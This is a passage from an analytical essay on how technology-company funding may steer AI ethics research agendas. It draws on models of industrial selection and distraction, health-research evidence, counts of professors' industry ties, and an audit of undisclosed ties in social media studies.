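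It is also unclear whose interests research on existential risk serves. Kumar suggests that AI companies may fund it because it makes their technology look enormously powerful. But it can also lead to laws that restrict those companies. Königs, who finds AI ethics too gloomy, still considers even a small chance of catastrophe an important subject.

### What sets company money apart

O'Connor's point that companies often have a dangerous product to protect does distinguish Google from Mellon. If a professor with a Google grant persuades a city not to ban face recognition, a company may sell more of it. No result in a Mellon-funded history of Panjab would earn the foundation anything.

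But the distinction is about motive, and a funder can change what people study whatever its motive. If Abdalla and Abdalla are right that incentives distort research without anyone intending it, foundation money should distort research too. A company's motive is a reason to expect the distortion to favour its product, but not a reason to expect a larger distortion.

The distinction is harder to apply when a foundation's donor owns part of an AI company. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. A donor in that position gains if the company does well, so O'Connor's reason for suspicion applies to the donor even though the foundation sells nothing. If the donor plans to give the shares away, the foundation may gain as well.

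A donor's shares in an AI company do not show which research the donor would want. A tobacco company could easily tell which findings would hurt its sales, but a shareholder in an AI company might lose money if research on catastrophic risk led to strict regulation, or make money if the rules were harder on smaller rivals. The donor may also believe that the risk is serious, and have bought the shares for that reason. The investment is a conflict of interest in each case, but it is not evidence that the grants served the company.

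Ordinary disclosure would miss such a conflict. An author who names the foundation has followed the usual rules, but a reader who doesn't know about the donor's investments will think the money came from a charity with no stake in AI. Foundations could fix this by publishing their main donors' holdings in AI companies. They should list only large holdings, since many professors have pension funds that own some shares in Google's parent company. Publishing small holdings as well would repeat the mistake of the campaigners who listed scholars for remote links to Google.

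### Why opposite biases may not cancel

Kumar claims that funded enthusiasts reduce an imbalance. Königs considers the reverse argument as an objection to his own view, namely that gloomy ethicists may be useful because they offset the technology industry's optimism. He rejects this, partly because the industry is not the only other influence on public opinion. Some legislators are keen to regulate, unions want to protect jobs, and people in general fear losses more than they value gains. Nobody knows whether society would be too positive or too negative about AI without the ethicists, so he would rather they tried to be neutral.

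The same reasoning counts against Kumar, because if we don't know how far the field leans, we can't know that company money corrects it by the right amount. Königs cites the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, who points out that individual biases can cancel when they pull in opposite directions, but not when a large group leans the same way. To cancel, biases also have to concern the same question.

Suppose AI ethicists publish 100 papers on face recognition, 80 critical and 20 favourable, when the evidence would justify 60 and 40. If a company pays for 20 more favourable papers, the critical share falls from 80% to 67%, closer to the justified 60%. Kumar is right about this. But suppose the company's grants also lead 30 of the critics to measure error rates instead of asking whether the police should use the software at all. Their papers are still critical, so the count of critical and favourable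 papers stays the same. The field has still lost 30 papers on whether to use the software, and the 20 favourable ones do not replace them.

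## Can money steer a field without altering any result?

The four views differ partly on questions of fact: whether company money can change a field in which every researcher is honest, how many AI ethics scholars have taken such money and how often they hide it, and whether sponsorship has influenced FAccT. The first question is central because a professor with a company grant can often say truthfully that nobody asked her to change a word. Her statement doesn't defend the funding if money can bias a field anyway, but if it can't, anyone alleging capture needs evidence that companies have corrupted particular people.

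### Choosing researchers who already agree

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, start from a disaster in medicine. Irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, precede most heart attacks, and in the 1970s some cardiologists thought that suppressing them with drugs would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this, warned that the drugs could be dangerous and that most patients with arrhythmias needed no treatment. His group tested drugs by counting deaths, which takes years, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more enthusiastic, counted arrhythmias, which takes days or weeks.

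Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views did not change when he took industry money, but the money let him and others with similar views publish a great deal. They went on to write textbooks and advise the US drug regulator, and their quick test became the default, even among researchers without industry funding. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had already killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands. Many industry-funded researchers helped lead that trial, which is good evidence that they were honest.

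Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection, and built a computer model to check that it could work without any dishonesty. In the model, 20 researchers compare a drug that succeeds 45% of the time with no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials per round of whichever option she believes is better. She then uses Bayes' rule to update her belief based on her own results and her colleagues'. Because researchers use different methods, the drug might seem to succeed 42% of the time in one laboratory and 49% in another. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. A researcher who runs twice as many trials is twice as likely to be copied.

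The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look sufficiently better than it is, which in one set of simulations meant a success rate above 48%. The money pays only for extra trials. For example, a researcher who goes from 75 trials a round to 175 has 2.3 times as much influence on newcomers as before, and her colleagues see more of her results. Even small amounts of funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts made it less likely still.

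Communities with very different methods often reached the wrong answer even without a company. But when everyone used the same method, the company had no influence, because there were no favourable researchers to choose.

In the drug case, Morganroth and Lown used different tests for the same question, and researchers in the field came to believe something false. Agenda bias differs because the researchers ask different questions. If a company chose among such researchers in AI ethics, it could change the field's direction without leading its researchers to believe anything false.

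### Why variety may not protect a field

Philosophers of science often recommend diversity, because people with different assumptions catch one another's mistakes. Industrial selection lets a company exploit this diversity, since a varied field is more likely to include someone whose work suits the company.

Holman and Bruner assumed that the company knew how favourable each researcher's method was, which made its task easier. A model published in 2023 drops that assumption. The company starts out knowing nothing about 100 scientists, funds some of them, looks at their results, and becomes more likely to fund the ones whose results it likes. It makes half of its choices at random so that it keeps finding useful people. The company still pulls the scientists away from the truth. This is easier when their methods vary more, and when the methods vary widely, most scientists end up believing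 the opposite of the truth.

In the 2023 model, only funded scientists produce evidence, so if the company is the sole funder, everything the community learns comes from people the company picked. AI ethics is different because a philosopher can write about face recognition without a grant. When the model included a second funder that chose scientists at random, the scientists' methods had to vary more before the company could shift the consensus.

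AI ethics researchers disagree widely about both methods and conclusions, so a company that prefers better testing to a ban can easily find respected scholars who sincerely agree. Making the field more uniform would be a poor remedy, though, because researchers who all think alike may share a mistake without noticing it.

### Accurate research that misleads

Industrial distraction works by changing what readers believe about causes. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) explains it with the example of Coca-Cola, which funded and publicised research on exercise and weight. Critics objected that the research shifted the blame for obesity from sugary drinks to inactivity, but they didn't accuse the scientists of fraud or poor work.

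We reason this way in everyday life. If you are sneezing, you may suspect a cold. If you then hear that the pollen count is high, a cold becomes less likely because pollen could explain the sneezing, even though pollen does not prevent colds.

O'Connor and Freeborn give a numerical example. Suppose obesity has a 10% chance of rising if neither sugary drinks nor inactivity causes it, an 80% chance if only one of them does, and a 90% chance if both do. A reader starts out 60% confident that sugary drinks are a cause and 40% confident that inactivity is. When she learns that obesity has risen, she should raise these figures to about 77% and 52%. If good research then convinces her that inactivity is definitely a cause, her confidence that sugary drinks are also a cause should fall from 77% to about 63%. She has read nothing false and has reasoned correctly, but she now has less reason to support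 a soda tax.

O'Connor and Freeborn locate the harm in the studies on sugary drinks that she didn't see. She has seen a lopsided selection of the evidence, and if she had also read as much good research on sugary drinks, her confidence in that cause might have risen again. This is their answer to the objection that she was simply too sure about soda before and that true information has corrected her.

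The sugar industry used the same technique in the mid-twentieth century, when it funded research linking dietary fat to heart disease. At about the same time, egg and dairy groups funded research linking heart disease to sugar. Historians cited by O'Connor and Freeborn found little evidence that the money changed either side's findings. Each industry gained by blaming the other's product, so research on both causes got funding. AI companies are less likely to balance one another this way, since most sell similar products and would dislike the same laws.

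Accurate research can also distract people by drawing attention to only some of a policy's effects. Opponents of wind power point to real studies of turbines that kill birds. O'Connor and Freeborn imagine someone who thinks a policy has an 80% chance of doing some good and a 50% chance of doing an equal amount of harm. She supports it because its expected value is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If accurate research raises her estimate of the chance of harm to 90%, the expected value falls to −0.1 and she opposes it. A company that sells face recognition could fund accurate research on crimes that the police would fail to solve under a ban. Legislators would also need research on wrongful arrests to compare the two harms.

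Technology companies have an obvious opportunity to distract from the design of their products, because most harms from those products involve both the design and the people who use them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage users from sharing false posts. Such labels may be worth having, but research on them focuses on changing users' behaviour.

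### An illustration with 100 researchers

An invented example shows how choosing which research to fund can change a field's agenda. Suppose 100 honest researchers study the harms of a product. Half study users' choices and half study the product's design, and each publishes two papers a year. The product's maker prefers research on users, so it gives grants to 40% of that group, which doubles the recipients' output.

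Before the grants, each topic had 100 papers a year. Now 20 funded researchers write 80 papers on users' choices and the other 30 write 60, which makes 140. The design group still writes 100, so the share of papers on users' choices has risen from 50% to 58%.

Now suppose a new generation replaces the old one and divides between the topics in proportion to the papers it sees on each. The company again funds 40% of those who study users. Each generation multiplies the ratio of user papers to design papers by 1.4.

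| Round | Researchers studying users | Papers on users | Papers on design | Users' share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 140 | 100 | 58% |
| 2 | 58 | 163 | 83 | 66% |
| 3 | 66 | 185 | 68 | 73% |

The company funds more grants in each round because the group it likes is growing. But if it funded only 20 people per round, that group's share would still reach 65% and then 71%.

No paper in this example is false, and repeating the studies would confirm them all. Disclosing the funding on every paper would leave the shares unchanged. Readers also could not undo the shift by ignoring the company-funded papers. If they set aside all 80 in the first round, they would be left with 60 papers on users and 100 on design. That would understate the work on users, because the funded researchers would have written 40 papers on users even without the funding.

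The first round also supports the defenders of partnership, because the field has gained 40 papers and lost none. Research on design begins to shrink only when newcomers follow the money or the papers it produced. If the company stopped paying after the first round, the next generation would divide 58 to 42 instead of returning to an even split. The field would stay at 58 to 42 even though no author had a current grant to disclose.

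### What would stop the drift

An independent funder could restore the balance by doubling the output of 20 researchers who study design. It would have to target them specifically, because rewarding productive researchers in general could make things worse. Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their model that supported everyone who ran more than a set number of trials. Company money helped some researchers pass that threshold, so they received public money too, and the community became less reliable. When the public funder ignored trials that the company had paid for, its money helped considerably.

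A funder can ignore company-funded work only if it knows which work that is. Disclosure therefore helps public funders compensate, even though it does not change the shares by itself. O'Connor and Freeborn would go further and have a public body distribute the companies' money, perhaps partly by lottery. A lottery among good proposals would not favour researchers for having had grants before.

The drift would also stop if newcomers looked for neglected topics. A doctoral student who sees 140 papers on users and 100 on design might well choose design, where it is easier to say something new. Academic careers reward originality, so this is a serious objection to the example. But a student also needs a supervisor, and productive researchers with grants can take on more students. Which pressure is stronger probably varies by field.

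A lopsided literature would do less harm if readers did not judge a topic's importance by the number of papers on it. A legislator who read one good review of each topic would learn about both. O'Connor and Freeborn suggest requiring companies to supply context, so that Coca-Cola could publicise research on inactivity only if it also mentioned the link between soda and diabetes. Such a rule would make company publicity less misleading, but it would not address funding's influence on which topics students choose to research.

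The illustration also depends on how much a grant increases output. Money can readily pay for more drug trials. A company fellowship may let a philosopher teach less and write more, but she is unlikely to write twice as much, and some grants pay for work that a university would have supported anyway. If the company raised its researchers' output by only 10%, the share of papers on users would be 51% after the first round and about 53% after the third.

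An established field takes decades to turn over fully, so the three rounds in the table could last longer than the company. AI ethics could change faster because it is young and growing, so newcomers can shift its balance before anyone retires.

### Evidence from health research

Researchers have looked for agenda bias mainly in health. In 2018 a team at the University of Sydney reviewed 36 studies of such bias. The university's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) lists tobacco, drugs, food, mining, chemicals and alcohol among the industries covered.

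Nineteen of the 36 studies compared research topics across sponsors and found that companies tend to favour questions about products and activities that can be sold. Seven used internal company documents, which revealed strategies for reshaping whole fields around topics that helped the companies in court or with regulators. The other ten used surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that sponsorship could affect their priorities. The review concluded that companies can draw research away from the questions that matter most for public health.

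The comparisons show, unsurprisingly, that companies fund different topics from other sponsors. They do not show that the whole field shifted, because public funders might have filled the gaps. The documents are better evidence of steering because they record what companies were trying to do, but they come mostly from industries that courts forced to open their files.

Lisa Bero, a professor of medicine and public health who worked on the review, gave examples in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Research funded by the gambling industry tends to emphasise the psychology and genes of people who become addicted. Tobacco companies funded research through the Center for Indoor Air Research, whose peer-reviewed projects examined such things as carpet fumes and whether office plants improve the air, but never second-hand smoke.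 The centre also ran projects on second-hand smoke without peer review, which the companies used in court cases instead of publishing them in journals.

Bero also cited an analysis in which research funded by Coca-Cola was much more likely to be about exercise than about sugar. It covered 204 publications from projects funded by Coca-Cola or the confectioner Mars. About 46% of the Coca-Cola papers dealt with physical activity. Only 47 of all 204 papers studied a product or ingredient that the sponsor sold, and 33 of these had conclusions that favoured it. Someone looking for a funding effect on results would examine those 47 papers and have little reason to look at the other 157, where any distraction from the sponsor's products would be. However, the analysis had no comparison group, so it can't show how much scientists would have studied exercise without Coca-Cola's money.

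*Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (Fabbri, Chartres and Bero, 2017) did compare studies by funder. It sorted 121 long-term studies of diet and obesity by topic and found no significant difference in topics between those with food industry funding and the rest. But only about ten of the studies (8.3%) disclosed such funding, so the comparison would miss all but a very large difference. Any undisclosed sponsorship would also have put studies in the wrong group. The result is weak evidence against agenda bias, and it shows how poor disclosure makes such bias hard to measure.

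Studies of universities more generally disagree about whether working with companies skews academic agendas. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some that found it had and others that found no significant skew. It criticises both sets of studies for relying on interviews, surveys and case studies, since researchers may not notice what has influenced them. That criticism also applies to the ten survey and interview studies in the Sydney review.

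According to *What, Me Worry?* (2021), specialists in research policy generally find partnerships between companies and universities beneficial, while philosophers of science almost all find them corrosive. The ideas of selection and distraction come from the philosophers, and a specialist in research policy might have chosen different cases.

Outside health, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry-tied and independent research on social media differed in topic, but could not tell whether companies had changed researchers' priorities or had picked people who already shared the companies' priorities. In the selection models, picking people is enough to shift a field, so the distinction matters mainly for how we should judge the researchers.

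### What a company-friendly agenda would look like in AI ethics

Suppose a program for screening job applicants recommends 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 equally qualified women. Researchers doing a technical study of fairness would measure that gap, choose a statistical definition of fairness, and adjust the program until the gap closed. Researchers studying power would ask who chose the program's criteria and whether a rejected applicant could challenge the decision. Others might ask whether employers should let software rank people at all.

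Ochigame argues that companies prefer adjustments to bans, which suggests that the seller would rather pay for the technical study. That study makes the program easier to defend in court, while the study of power might lead to costly duties, such as explaining each rejection. A company that wanted a research agenda that suited it would therefore fund work on technical measures of fairness before work on power or on whether to build the system.

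The idea that company money steers AI ethics research without altering any result is only a hypothesis, and evidence about soda and cigarettes cannot confirm it. A large amount of technical work in the field would not confirm it either, because such work would be popular even without company money.

Many people came to AI ethics from computer science and study what they were trained to study. They can often test a program for bias in a few weeks with public data, whereas a study of how a police force uses face recognition may take years and require the force's permission. The cardiologists who counted arrhythmias could likewise get results sooner than those who counted deaths. In a system that rewards publication, quick methods tend to spread regardless of who funds them.

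Discrimination law also creates demand for technical work, since courts and regulators often compare how an employer treats different groups. Public funders may prefer technical work too. The programme that Amazon shared with the US National Science Foundation required "computational innovation" of every project, but the foundation funds much computer science and might have required this without Amazon. Technical research also often needs computing power and data, while a philosopher needs little more than a library to ask whether a system should exist. Companies may pay for technical work partly because researchers need more money to do it.

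Technical results can also hurt a company. A high error rate for black faces embarrasses the company that sells the facial recognition software and gives campaigners a reason to demand a ban. People may first start to ask about power after seeing unfairness measured. The number of technical papers would therefore be a poor measure of how well a research agenda suits the industry. It would be better to count how often papers consider the option of not using the system.

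A study could separate the effect of the money from these other causes by comparing researchers who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one, and looking at what each group and its students worked on five years later. If the winners and their students had moved further towards technical fixes than the other group, the grants would be the likely reason. If the winners had only published more on the topics they already studied, that would point to selection. The comparison would still miss anyone who never applied because the call for proposals didn't cover their question.

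## How many AI ethics scholars have had company money?

The example of 100 researchers assumed that a company funds 20 of them. Nobody knows the real number for AI ethics, but Abdalla and Abdalla counted the industry ties of professors in four leading computer science departments, at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Their figures describe those departments in 2020.

### Professors at four universities

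The brothers listed all 267 tenure-track research professors in the four departments and searched their websites and CVs. They recorded whether each professor had ever received a grant, an award, or funding for doctoral or postdoctoral training from a large technology company, or had worked for one, including as an intern or consultant. If they could not find enough information, they wrote "unknown". They checked for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Uber and OpenAI, but not others such as Oracle and Netflix, so they missed some of the industry's money.

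The study counted as an ethics professor anyone who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020, and 49 people qualified. This definition is broad, so a computer vision specialist who once co-wrote a paper on biased photographs counts as much as someone who studies only those subjects.

| Group | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
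|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct funding: ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| Direct funding: all AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Direct funding: all computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Any tie: ethics | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |
| Any tie: all AI | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56–93% |
| Any tie: all computer science | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |

The brothers' main percentages leave out the unknown cases, which are 16 of the 49 ethics professors. The share with direct funding would be 39% (19 of 49) if none of those 16 had it, and 71% (35 of 49) if all of them did. For ties of any kind, the same calculation gives 65% and 98%. Even at 65%, most ethics professors in the four departments had some tie to a large technology company at some point in their careers.

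The 97% is probably too high as an estimate for all 49, because one mention of a summer internship is enough to prove a tie, while ruling one out requires a fairly complete record of someone's career. At MIT, for example, the brothers could tell that two ethics professors had no direct funding, but they marked both "unknown" for ties of any kind.

The brothers treated every detailed CV as comprehensive, but they acknowledge that some people may have left awards out, so even the top of each range isn't a firm limit. Mohamed Abdalla and other colleagues later used a similar method to study authors at a conference on language processing (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023, *The Elephant in the Room*). A second person rechecked 20 of those authors. The two sets of answers agreed in 85% of cases on whether someone had a company grant, but in only 71% on internships. They usually differed because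 one person had found information that the other had missed.

Ethics professors were no more likely to have direct company funding than AI professors in general. If all the ethics professors also belong to the AI group, 29 of the remaining 50 AI professors with known funding had company money, or 58%, the same share as among the ethics professors. Among computer scientists outside AI, the share was 44%. Companies seem to have paid for a lot of AI research, whether or not the professors also wrote about ethics, so the count gives no sign that they singled out ethicists. It also can't show whether companies chose ethicists whose views they liked, because it didn't cover anyone's views.

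Ties of any kind were somewhat more common among ethics professors (97%) than among AI professors (88%), but the difference amounts to about three people. Of the 33 ethics professors with known histories, 32 had a tie, and 29 would have had one at the AI professors' rate.

The paper's breakdown by school also contains a mistake. For AI professors with any tie, the rows for Stanford and Berkeley repeat the figures for ethics professors, so the four schools add up to 61 people with ties, but the paper gives a total of 75. The total is probably right, since it covers 135 professors, the same number as in the brothers' table of direct funding for AI.

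### How other writers quote the count

Abdalla and Abdalla found that 84% of professors with known histories in four computer science departments had at some point had a tie to industry, even if only an internship, and that 52% had received a company grant or award. Princeton CITP misreported the first figure in a post on conference funding, writing that "84% of CS professors receive at least some industry funding", which also makes the payments sound current. Abdalla and Abdalla warned that these are elite departments and that the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

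Young and colleagues wrote that "a large majority" of AI ethics faculty at top American computer science departments had received funding from large technology companies. The figure was 58% of those whose funding was known, and one of the four departments studied is in Canada.

The brothers' own wording encourages such mistakes. They wrote that 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", though they had counted awards received at any time and for any purpose. A professor who won a Google award for database research in 2009 and co-wrote one paper on fairness in 2019 would be part of the 58%.

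### Commentaries and workshops

Abdalla and Abdalla also looked at commentaries in *Nature* and *Science* to see who shapes the debate outside computer science. They searched for pieces published after 2015 that contained "machine learning" together with "fairness", "bias", "ethics", "racist" or "disparity". They excluded articles by the journals' own journalists, which left 51 pieces, 17 of them about AI and society. Ten of those 17 (59%) had at least one author who had at some time received money, including consulting fees, from one of the 14 companies.

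The brothers describe the 17 as all the position papers "ever published" on the subject, but their search would have missed older pieces and any that used only the term "artificial intelligence". The 59% is also a share of commentaries, not of authors. If each commentary had four authors, and each author independently had a 20% chance of an industry tie, the chance that none of the four had one would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. About 59% of the commentaries would then have at least one author with a tie, even though only a fifth of the authors had one.

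This figure has been misdescribed too. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) describes it as 59% of the papers on ethics in "top AI journals", but it covers only 17 commentaries in two general science journals.

The brothers checked who had organised the workshops on ethics and fairness at the NeurIPS conference from 2015 to 2019. All but one workshop had at least one organiser who worked for a large technology company or had recently done so. The exception was a workshop on AI in financial services, which featured four heads of AI from big banks.

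### Company authors at AI ethics conferences

Other researchers have counted papers with a company employee as an author. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) examined 851 papers from FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms. Between 2018 and 2022, roughly 20% to 23% of these papers each year had a company author, with no clear rise. At ten general AI conferences, the share grew from 29% to 37% in the same period. In a broader set of 36,022 papers on responsible AI, found by keyword search, the share was about 15% or less.

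More recent work gives a similar figure for a narrower topic. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle the ethics of their own AI systems, and about 20% of the studies have an author from industry. One might expect a higher share, since outsiders need a company's cooperation to interview its staff.

The 20% and the brothers' 97% measure different things. Abdalla and Abdalla asked whether a professor had ever had a tie to a company, so one who spent a summer at Microsoft as a student would count. Ahmed and colleagues asked whether anyone who signed a particular paper worked for a company, so a professor whose whole laboratory runs on a Google grant would count as purely academic.

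Company researchers are much more prominent among the most-cited papers. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three conferences had a company author, and six had only company authors. Ten of the 50 had a Google author, and nine had a Microsoft author.

Ahmed and colleagues also compared topics, using the abstracts of 391 papers by company researchers alone and 10,408 by academics alone. The company researchers wrote more about making AI systems explainable and about technical measures of fairness, and less about human rights, the environment and moral questions. This is consistent with companies preferring technical fixes. The comparison can't show that company money moves professors towards those topics, because Ahmed and colleagues left out papers that academics and company researchers wrote together and did not look at grants. They also found that company researchers tended to take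 up certain topics after academics had introduced them.

### Language processing

Research on how computers process language has better records, because the field keeps nearly all its papers in one public archive. Bosten and Kleinberg labelled the affiliations on 58,687 papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that 27.65% had at least one author from industry. The share stayed below a quarter between 2002 and 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022, and was still more than a third in 2024. Only 1,574 papers came entirely from companies, so about nine in ten papers with an industry author also had an author from outside industry.

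These counts depend heavily on which companies and papers the researchers include. Abdalla and colleagues found a company author on 14% of language-processing papers from 2022, less than half of Bosten and Kleinberg's figure. Abdalla's team counted only the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange, a list that may leave out private firms such as OpenAI. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) gives 44% for the same year, from a sample of 100 papers at EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences. Company authors are especially common there, appearing on 35% of EMNLP papers over the whole period in Bosten and Kleinberg's data, compared with 18% of workshop papers.

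Abdalla and colleagues also looked up the careers of 681 authors from another leading conference in 2022. Of the professors with enough information online, 66% had received company funding. The share was 72% in the United States and 69% in China, but 38% in Europe. If AI ethics follows the same pattern, the four North American departments in the 2020 count would be a poor guide to European ones. Of the students with information online, 74% had held a company scholarship or internship, so many will have an industry tie before they write their own research proposal.

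### Funding and citations

Gnewuch and Ruas counted the grants acknowledged in 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022, not including FAccT or AIES. About 10% of the papers acknowledged company funding, 51% named only public or non-profit funders, and the rest named none. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The true shares are probably higher, because authors often leave funders out, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues found in social media research.

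The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. Citations matter to the argument about agendas because newcomers to a field tend to start with highly cited papers. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, likewise found that papers with a company author attract significantly more citations and more attention online.

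Gnewuch and Ruas's comparison of citation impact is unsound. They report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. They got these figures by dividing each group's h-index by the number of papers in that group. A group's h-index is the largest number h for which h of its papers have at least h citations each. It was 570 for company-funded papers and 893 for papers with other funding, so a company-funded paper needed only 570 citations to count as high impact, while a paper with other funding needed 893.

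Dividing the h-index by the number of papers also favours small groups. Ten papers with 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 citation have an h-index of 5, or 50% of the papers, because six have at least five citations but only five have at least six. Twenty papers, two with each of those citation counts, have an h-index of 7, or 35% of the papers, even though the pattern of citations is the same. There were more than five times as many papers with other funding as with company funding, so this flaw could account for part of the gap.

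Gnewuch and Ruas also overstate how much of the variation in citations funding explains. They found a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations, and concluded that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%. They also describe company-funded research as increasingly insular because it cites other company-funded papers more than average, but by the same measure, publicly funded papers and unfunded papers cited their own categories even more disproportionately.

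The difference between the medians doesn't depend on any of these errors, but it has several possible causes. Companies release software and data, such as Meta's machine learning library PyTorch, that other researchers use and cite. They can pay for experiments that universities can't afford. They may also choose researchers whose work already attracts attention, in which case many of these papers would have done well without the money.

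### From ties to effects

These counts show that ties are common, but they don't measure the effect of those ties. A "yes" in the brothers' data could mean one summer's work 15 years ago or most of a laboratory's current budget. It doesn't show what the money was for or whether the company could comment on drafts.

In a comment on the Princeton post, Thomas Dietterich objected that nobody had shown that companies control the research agenda. He suggested that companies, by hiring so many professors, may instead have let academically minded people set the agenda of their laboratories. The counts fit this suggestion as well as they fit the capture view, since they would include a professor who joined Google part-time whichever side influenced the other. Dietterich was more concerned about research on power and on AI's effects on society. He wanted companies that fund such research to have no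 say in its details, and he wanted governments and foundations to support it steadily.

In the four departments, scholars with ties of any kind can't be compared with scholars without them, because the brothers found only one ethics professor who clearly had none. Nineteen professors had direct funding and 14 didn't, but these groups are too small for a reliable comparison. Suppose 12 of the 19 funded professors (63%) and 5 of the 14 unfunded ones (36%) wrote mainly about technical fixes. A gap that large would still turn up by chance more than one time in ten.

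Philosophers might be a better comparison, since they can do much of their work without grants, and more of them have probably never had an industry tie. But O'Connor and Callender describe ties between philosophers and AI companies as "especially common" now. To check this, someone would have to go through the CVs in philosophy departments, as the Abdallas did for computer science, preferably recording the date, amount and purpose of each payment. They would also have to update the list of companies, because Anthropic did not exist in 2020.

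## What an audit of undisclosed ties found in social media research

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI ethics scholars leave company money out of their papers. Doing so would require comparing the ties they disclose with the ties found in other records. Abdalla and Abdalla counted professors' ties, and Bosten and Kleinberg counted the company affiliations printed on papers, but neither count shows how many ties authors left out. The nearest attempt in computer science, *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), covered almost 11,000 conference papers and found that authors rarely disclosed conflicts of interest.

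In January 2026, Bak-Coleman and colleagues published an audit of undisclosed industry ties in social media research. Some of the same companies fund both social media and AI ethics research, and researchers in both fields often need data that only a company holds. The audit's percentages cover only social media papers in a few famous journals, so the figures for AI ethics could be higher or lower.

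### How the audit worked

Bak-Coleman and colleagues collected 295 articles by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, such as *Nature Communications*. They looked for years in which each author had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or collaborated with its employees. All four own social media platforms, including Google's YouTube and Microsoft's LinkedIn. The records came from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly papers, and from the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. The team checked every funding and employment tie by hand against a second source.

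A paper had a "disclosable tie" if at least one author had such a link within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years. The link did not have to concern the paper's topic. A Google grant would count for an article about Facebook, since findings about a competitor, or about social media in general, can affect Google.

| What the team looked for | Share of papers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
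| A company employee among the authors | 8% | 5–12% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% | 10–17% |
| A tie visible anywhere in the paper | 20% | 15–25% |
| A disclosable tie in public records | 49% | 43–55% |
| A disclosable tie, among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests | 42% | 36–49% |

One paper in five disclosed a tie, though about half had one. Authors were no more likely to disclose ties in recent years than in earlier ones, even though the share of papers with ties began to rise in 2020.

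The 42% figure, about 95 papers, is the most damaging because the researchers had declared no competing interests. However, only about 86 of the 295 papers had a tie that readers could not see at all, so roughly ten of the 95 must have shown it somewhere else, such as in the acknowledgements. In those ten cases, the researchers did not hide the tie and presumably didn't think of it as a competing interest.

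### A small group with most of the ties

Half the papers had a tie, but only 21% of the authors did, because a paper counted as having a tie if even one of its authors had one. Meta had links with 14% of the authors, Google with 8%, Microsoft with 6% and X with 1%.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also added up the years in which each author had received funding from or collaborated with a company, counting each company separately. Three years with both Meta and Google would make six company-years. Authors averaged 1.27 company-years, and the highest total was 33. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all company-years.

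That is a high concentration, but it is less extreme than it sounds because most authors had no tie. Even if everyone with a tie had the same number of company-years, the top tenth of authors would have held nearly half of the total. The measure also counts years, not dollars, so a small three-year grant counts for more than a large one-year grant.

Authors with three or more of these papers were likely to have a tie to a company, and those with six or more almost always had one. Authors with ten years of ties disclosed them in about 58% of their papers, only slightly more than the roughly 52% for those with a single year, and the difference could be due to chance.

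### Editors, reviewers and the figure of 80%

The team could identify 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers. Of these editors, 34% had a disclosable tie, and editors with current ties handled 35% of the papers. None of the published papers mentioned an editor's tie, but journals rarely print editors' declarations, so some of these editors may have told the journal about their ties.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that editors were nearly twice as likely as authors to have a tie. This comparison is unfair to editors because the team checked both public records and CVs for them, but only public records for authors. The public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If they are equally incomplete for authors, the share of authors with ties may be much higher than the 21% the team found, and the gap between authors and editors could disappear.

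Another finding about editors is more worrying but rests on very few cases. About 11% of the papers handled by editors with ties, or around six papers, had an author who had recently published with the editor. The team found no such case among papers handled by the other editors.

Reviewers are harder to study because journals usually keep their names secret. The team found 82 named reviewers on 49 papers, and about 30% of them had a tie recent enough to count. If each paper has two reviewers, each with a 30% chance of a tie, the chance that neither has one is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so about 51% of papers would have at least one reviewer with a tie. The team applied this calculation to the papers that had no known tie among their authors or editors, and estimated that 79.9% of all the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie.

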